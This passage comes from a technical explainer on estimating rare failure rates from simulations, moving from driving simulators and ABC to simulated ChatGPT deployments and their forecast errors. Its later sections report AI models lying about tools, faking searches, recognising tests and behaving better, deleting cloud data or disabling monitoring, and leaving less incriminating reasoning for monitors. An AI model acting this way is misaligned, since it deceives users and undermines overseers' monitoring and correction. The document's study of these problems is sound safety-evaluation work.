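| 50,000 | 0.07 points | 0.81 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.81 points |

After 50,000 scenarios, the road rate is an estimated 0.57 points above the simulator's. The 95% interval, from 1.0 point below to 2.2 points above, is wide because only 17 near misses occurred on the road.

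Correcting the simulator's rate for the gap doesn't help. Adding the estimated 0.57 points to 2.83% gives back the road estimate of 3.4%, with the same standard error as before, because the result from the 50,000 simulated scenarios cancels out.

The small road sample also limits how strict the test can be. With 500 road scenarios, even a simulator with a failure rate of exactly 3.4% and unlimited runs could not pass with an ε below 1.6 percentage points, nearly half that rate. Reducing ε to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 11,000 road scenarios.

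The developers could get a more precise estimate from the same road data by matching scenarios one by one. Suppose they recreate all 500 in the simulator, which also produces 17 near misses, 14 of them in the same scenarios as on the road. The standard error of the gap is then 0.49 points instead of 0.81. Combined with the 50,000 simulated scenarios, the matched scenarios estimate the road rate about as precisely as 1,300 road scenarios would. This gain depends on near misses occurring in the same scenarios in the simulator as on the road, and the developers need real near misses to check that.

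When failures are very rare, the test can pass a useless simulator. If a vehicle fails in 1 scenario in 1,000, it has a 61% chance of completing 500 road scenarios without failing. If it does, a simulator that never produces a failure matches the road results exactly. The normal approximation also puts the standard error at zero, so the simulator passes at any ε.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a small road sample can make the test's result misleading in this way. They add that a vehicle can fail at the same rate in simulation and on the road but in quite different situations, and that the test counts a missed hazard the same as a false alarm, although a missed hazard is much worse. They would therefore count a pass only alongside other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

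### When no parameter value fits

Calibration can make the simulator match the road if some setting of its parameters reproduces the real data. If none does, the simulator is misspecified. According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), neural methods like the one for car-following still lack a clear theory of what happens under misspecification, whereas ABC has one.

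Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2019), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, consider summary statistics that settle on fixed values as the data grow. Let b₀ be the value for the real data and b(θ) the value for data simulated with parameters θ. The simulator is misspecified for ABC if

ε\* = the smallest distance between b₀ and b(θ), over all θ,

is greater than zero.

Under this definition, misspecification depends on the summaries as well as the simulator. A simulator with independent runs can produce any total number of failures. If the total is the only summary, such a simulator never counts as misspecified, even if the real failures are heavily clustered.

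Adding a second summary statistic can reveal that the simulator doesn't fit the data, but it can also make the estimate worse. In the audit of 1,000 prompts with ten runs each, one prompt failed all ten times. Suppose the auditor compares simulated audits with the real one on the number of failures (10) and the number of failing prompts (1). If the simulated runs are independent, rare failures nearly always fall on different prompts, so the two simulated numbers are nearly always equal. The closest common matches have five or six of each, about halfway between 10 and 1. With the log-uniform prior, keeping the closest 2% of simulated audits gives a failure rate of about 1 in 1,800. Matching only the number of failures would have given the observed rate, 1 in 1,000.

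Frazier and colleagues study the effect in an example with a known answer. The real data are 100 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The simulator assumes a variance of 1, while the true variance ranges from 0.5 to 5. The summaries are the sample mean and variance. The simulator can match any mean but not the variance, so if the true variance is 3, the smallest distance is 2. They simulate 25,000 data sets and keep the closest 1%.

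The estimate from plain rejection drifts slowly from the true mean as the mismatch grows. Regression adjustment, which can improve on plain rejection when the simulator is right, becomes unstable even at small mismatches. It fits a line to accepted simulations with variances near 1 and extends it to a real variance of 3, so even a small slope that arises by chance moves every draw a long way.

They also tried a modified adjustment that moves the draws towards the summaries the simulator produces at the plain ABC estimate, instead of towards the real summaries. This avoids the long extrapolation. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean in 1,000 repetitions.

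| True variance | Plain rejection | Regression adjustment | Modified adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulator correct) | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 71% |

Ordinary regression adjustment gave intervals about 0.38 wide in all three rows, although they should have been about 0.68 wide at a variance of 3. The modified method's coverage falls short mostly because the assumed variance is wrong. Even an exact Bayesian analysis that assumed a variance of 1 would have coverage of only 83% and 74% in the last two rows.

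Plain rejection does better partly because its intervals become wider. Once the variance mismatch dominates the distance, errors in the mean add little to it. An error of 0.5 raises the distance only from 2 to about 2.06. An auditor can't rely on this elsewhere, because Frazier and colleagues show that intervals from a misspecified simulator can have any level of coverage.

### The closest 1% always exists

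Setting the tolerance by percentage hides the mismatch. Keeping the closest 1% of 25,000 simulations always leaves 250 draws, whether the typical distance is 0.1 or 2, and those draws still give a normal-looking posterior with a mean and an interval. With a fixed tolerance well below 2, almost no simulations would have qualified, and the analyst would have noticed the mismatch.

An auditor who keeps a fixed percentage of simulations should therefore report the corresponding distance. Simulated audits show how large a distance is normal, as they do for a stalled run of ABC-SubSim.

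Frazier and colleagues offer two more formal checks. One is to plot the acceptance probability against the tolerance. If the simulator is right and has one unknown parameter, the acceptance probability falls roughly in a straight line as the tolerance shrinks. With k parameters, it falls in proportion to the kth power of the tolerance. If the simulator is wrong, the acceptance probability drops to almost zero once the tolerance is below ε\*. In the normal example, the plot was clearly curved once the true variance exceeded about 1.33.

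The other check compares the estimates from plain rejection and regression adjustment. With enough data and a small enough tolerance, the two estimates nearly agree if the simulator is right and converge to different values if it is wrong. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the analyst generates data sets from the simulator, runs both methods on each and finds the difference that only 5% of them exceed. With 100 such data sets, this check detected the wrong variance 96% of the time when the true variance was 2 and 99% of the time when it was 3.

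Rare failures make both checks harder to use. In the audit with two failures and a tolerance of two, the two estimates differed more than fourfold although the simulator was correct, so the auditor would have to set the cut-off using simulated audits with about as many failures as the real one. If the auditor matches the failure count exactly, they can vary only the other summaries' tolerances in the plot. Neither check can detect a mismatch in anything the summaries leave out.

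### Letting the summaries shift

One way to make ABC more robust is to give the simulator explicit permission to be wrong. Frazier, Drovandi and Loaiza-Maya (2020), in *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation*, add an unknown shift, γ, to each simulated summary:

shifted summary = simulated summary + γ.

The prior for γ is concentrated near zero but allows larger values, and ABC infers the shifts together with the other parameters. If the simulator can match a summary, the posterior for its γ stays close to the prior. If it can't, the posterior moves away from zero and so shows the analyst which summary is at fault. In the normal example with a variance of 3, this raised the coverage of regression adjustment from 61% to 99%, with much wider intervals. (The 61% differs from the 46% above because this study ran a million simulations and kept a smaller share.)

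Weerasinghe, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation*, first run ABC using only summaries that the simulator can match. They then start from the accepted draws and require a match on all the summaries, allowing those left out of the first step to shift. This keeps the number of shifts small and prevents a summary that the simulator cannot match from pulling the estimate away from those it can.

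One test of the method used data with two peaks and a model that can produce only one. For the parameter that controls tail weight, the 95% intervals from standard ABC missed the best-fitting value in all 50 data sets. The robust intervals contained it in all 50, with a posterior standard deviation more than seven times as large. Only the shift for the tail summary moved clearly away from zero, which correctly identified the feature that the model could not reproduce.

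For the audit in which one prompt failed ten times, the auditor would match the total number of failures first and let the number of failing prompts shift. If the prior allows a shift of about −9, the estimated failure rate returns to 1 in 1,000. But the interval would be only about a third as wide as it should be, because the simulated runs are still independent. The large shift is a sign that the simulator needs clustering, and the interval is unreliable until the auditor adds it.

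### Claims from few or no failures

None of these methods compensates for having too few real failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods could combine test results with prior knowledge, and point to *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to automated vehicles.

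An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for a tiny failure rate, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that the vehicle meets its design goal." Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

Let g be the goal, L the limit that the assessor wants to claim, and c the prior confidence that the goal is met. If testing produces no failures, the worst prior has only two possible values. It puts probability c on a failure rate of exactly g, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above L, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is at most L is

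c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ].

In the study's main example, L is the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. The RAND Corporation, using classical statistics with no prior, calculated 275 million miles.

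The same formula works for an AI audit. Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the auditor wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the auditor starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal, the claim takes about 830 clean runs. It takes about 3,270 at 50% confidence and about 5,710 at 10%. The rule of three gives about 3,000.

If the lowest rate that the auditor considers possible is 1 in a million, a single failure raises the number of runs needed from 830 to about 7,660. The worst prior now puts its 90% on that lowest rate, where even one failure would be very unlikely, so the failure counts heavily against the goal.

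The method can never support a claim stricter than the goal, however long testing continues. The prior confidence also needs evidence, which for vehicles might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. The worst prior depends on the question, because one that is cautious about whether the rate is below a limit can be too optimistic about the average rate.

### Clean simulated runs as evidence about real use

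Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to a vehicle that moves to a new city or receives new software. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the company is only 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch.

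An auditor could treat a simulator as the old setting and real use as the new one. The table below applies the formula to an invented audit. The auditor is 90% confident that the failure rate in the simulator is at most 1 in 10,000, considers 1 in a million the lowest possible rate, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the real rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The last two columns show how many real runs without a failure the auditor needs, depending on how confident the auditor is that the real rate is no higher than the simulated one.

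| Clean simulated runs | Real runs needed at 90% confidence | Real runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,730 | 950 |
| 2,000 | 1,320 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,060 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 9,300 |

A moderate amount of simulation reduces the real testing required, but a very long simulated record with no failures increases it. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 100,000 simulated runs should produce about ten failures. Seeing none suggests that the system almost never fails in the simulator, and under the worst prior, such a system has a real failure rate just above the limit.

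At 90% confidence, the auditor needs at least about 1,320 real runs, regardless of how many runs are simulated. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers the requirement to 950 real runs even with no simulation, but the evidence for that extra confidence has to come from outside the simulator.

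## OpenAI's simulated deployments: forecast rates checked against production

In the driving example, 17 real near misses were too few to show how far off the simulator was. OpenAI has made a similar comparison for ChatGPT with hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated the deployment of several GPT-5 models, forecast how often each would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release.

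OpenAI's simulated deployments use forward simulation, not ABC, but the results show how far simulated failure rates were from real ones, information that ABC users rarely have.

### From old conversations to a frozen forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
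2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader model label every reply for each tracked category. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, and the researchers freeze it along with the grader's instructions.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

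One use of the system is therefore a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by employees or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat and miss much of the business and agent use where a single failure could do serious harm.

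OpenAI tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern deception. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, since the analyses of earlier models were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

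### Large changes and unchanged rates

OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. They cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the older tests did so in 7.

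Three of the older tests' six misses were ties on extremism, where the tests found no failures in either model and so could not predict a change. Excluding those ties, the tests were right 7 times out of 10.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9, both little better than chance.

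Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies, and any method that can tell a common failure from a rare one will score well over such a range. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation is about 0.88, compared with 0.87 from simply repeating the rates observed for GPT-5.2.

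Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that simple alternative and found no overall gain. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time. *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, in The Decoder, reported the success on large changes but left out this comparison.

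The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 4% too low |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times too high |
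| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |

The overall test depends heavily on the most common failures. It scores each forecast by the probability the forecast gave the observed count, so it penalizes the same relative error about 100 times as much at a failure rate of 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000. The simulation would have had the better average if one category, fabricated facts, had been excluded. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the simulation helps with rare failures.

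The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This difference is partly due to how the researchers sorted the categories, since a forecast of no change will do well when rates change little.

The researchers also compared the simulated rates with rates estimated from the older tests. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

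For safety, the direction of the errors is more worrying than their average size. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, nine of them by more than a factor of 1.5. Seven were too high, but none by more than a factor of 1.5.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. If the researchers simulated about 200,000 replies, the forecast came from about three flagged cases. The real rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the gap.

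### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users start sending different messages after the release. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own deployment. The total error is then a product:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings / simulated rate on old openings).

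The first factor is the environment error, because the model and openings are the same and only the environment differs. The second is the error from using old openings, or *prefixes*. When one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference.

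Environment error is the same kind of bias as in the driving simulator, and simulating more conversations doesn't reduce it. But developers can estimate it before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and found a median error of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for harmful content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

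OpenAI also tries to cancel the bias by comparing the simulated new model with the simulated old one. The same idea gives a corrected forecast:

corrected forecast = old model's real rate × new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate.

Harassment by GPT-5.4 shows how this can help. For GPT-5.2, the simulation gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, about two thirds of the real rate of 56.0. Multiplying the original GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 to correct for this gives 54.4, which is much closer to the observed 63.4.

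The correction works only if the bias is the same for both models. Across the nine content categories in the older tests, it reduces GPT-5.4's typical error only from 1.48-fold to 1.39-fold, and it worsens the forecast for non-violent crime.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, but these are harder to fix. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within a single deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversation openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

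### Simulated tools and what a discriminator can detect

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step can depend on files, web services and earlier commands. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they use another language model to generate the tools' responses.

OpenAI tested its tool simulator on about 120,000 runs of Codex by its employees. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. A *discriminator*, a GPT-5.4 model instructed to pick out the real run, then compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all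 of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence that typical runs look realistic, but almost no evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose simulated runs match real ones except that they never contain a failure. A discriminator can then tell the two apart only when the real run contains a failure, which happens once in 100,000 pairs. It has to guess on all other pairs, so even a perfect discriminator is right only 50.0005% of the time.

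The next table extends the calculation to simulators that produce too many failures. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for the score to differ from 50% by two standard errors.

| Simulated failure rate, when the real rate is 1 in 100,000 | Best possible discriminator score | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50.0005% | 40 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.0045% | 490 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 4 million |
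| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 40,000 |

OpenAI's discriminator was right 50.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the simulator's failure rate was accurate, because a perfect discriminator would get the same score against a simulator that produced failures 1,000 times too often. A higher score would not prove that the rate was wrong either, since the discriminator might have noticed a harmless difference in formatting.

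Comparing failure rates directly is more informative. OpenAI reports that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This comparison can't measure very rare failures either, since 120,000 runs would contain only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI has kept using the method for coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 47.5% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, the figure was 42%, but that test used a newer discriminator model, which may have been better at the task. The GPT-5.6 simulation forecast more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, which supports the method better than any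 discriminator score does.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast too low. To measure this risk for GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

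| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise, often from their format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Simulated conversations lack most of these clues because real users wrote the openings. Most of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

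Similar averages don't rule out a large bias in the forecast for a rare failure. Suppose a model would fail on 10 openings in 100,000, but in the simulation it recognises 9 of those 10 as tests and behaves well. The forecast would be a tenth of the true rate, but those nine cases would add only 0.009 percentage points to the share of conversations that the model recognises as tests, too little to notice next to 5.1%.

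A reader of Williams and colleagues' forum post asked which situations make a model suspect a test, and whether those situations also matter for safety. A reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that changed after the model last read it. The situations that raise suspicion and those that matter for safety therefore seem to overlap, since Williams and colleagues say unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

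The problem has grown with newer models. OpenAI simulated Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

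OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

The monitor may also have caught a smaller share of Astra's serious misbehaviour than of Sol's. It relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information. If the share caught were half as large, that alone would explain nearly all of the drop from 73 flags to 34. There is no direct evidence that it fell that far, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning.

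### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside auditors can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share in exchange for free access to older models. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons.

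Forecast accuracy differed greatly between kinds of failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. The public conversations contain little agentic work. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

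Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found anything misaligned in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may just reflect general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Even a correct ranking isn't enough for an auditor to work out how often any of the models fails.

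An auditor could use WildChat to estimate the rate of ordinary chat failures to within roughly a factor of ten. The evidence for that accuracy comes only from OpenAI's models, because checking it requires private data that other companies would have to analyse themselves.

### Past errors as an error model

Past forecast errors could replace an ABC tolerance, just as a grader's measured mistakes can. OpenAI has not published such an analysis, and the following example is only an illustration.

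Suppose a simulated deployment of a new model produces 20 flagged replies in 200,000, a forecast of 10 per 100,000. The GPT-5.4 study provides 20 past ratios of real rate to forecast, from 0.67 for self-harm to 21 for calculator hacking. The auditor can then run ABC as follows:

1. Draw a candidate for the real rate from a log-uniform prior.
2. Pick one of the 20 past ratios at random and divide the candidate by it. The result is the rate that the simulated deployment would show.
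3. Draw a number of flagged replies in 200,000 at that rate.
4. Keep the candidate if the number is exactly 20.

The tolerance on the count is zero, and all the allowance for error comes from the record. About 1 in 20 accepted rates come from the calculator-hacking ratio and are near 200 per 100,000. Nearly all the others are between 5 and 45. Including calculator hacking, a single past miss, raises the posterior mean from about 15 to about 24.

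A simpler calculation, which needs no prior, supports a similar warning. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 21 errors, there is a 1 in 21 chance that it is larger than all 20 past errors. An upper limit with about 95% confidence is then 21 times the forecast, or roughly 210 per 100,000.

If the simulation finds no failures in 200,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000 on the simulated rate. If the simulation is off by as much as it was for calculator hacking, the real rate could still be about 31 per 100,000.

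These calculations make the strong assumption that the next error will come from the same distribution as the 20 past errors. All 20 came from one release and one simulation pipeline, so they probably share causes and carry less information than 20 independent errors. Errors for deception may also differ from errors for harmful content. Some of the spread in the past ratios comes from small counts, and step 3 adds that kind of noise again. A better error model would separate chance from bias and use several releases.

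It would also need a stable pipeline. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly check them against real use. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies. Three months later, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from changes in the measurement or the traffic, and errors recorded under the old pipeline may not apply to the new one.

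Even a long and stable record would show only how accurately the method forecasts the grader's flags, not how accurately it forecasts real failures. The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses a kind of failure in both, the forecast will look accurate while that failure goes uncounted. An auditor would have to measure the grader's mistakes separately.

### Failures too rare or too new to appear

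New kinds of misbehaviour must occur more often than known kinds to be detected. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence that the audit can find new behaviours in a simulated deployment is that it detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that test was retrospective and the behaviour was fairly common.

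Some failures may also take more than one reply to develop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. A simulation that regenerates only the last turn of an old conversation could easily miss failures that build up over hours of work.

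For known failures, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such simulations would contain none.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. But if a new model can do things its predecessor could not, the old conversations may never trigger the failure, and reweighting them would not reveal it.
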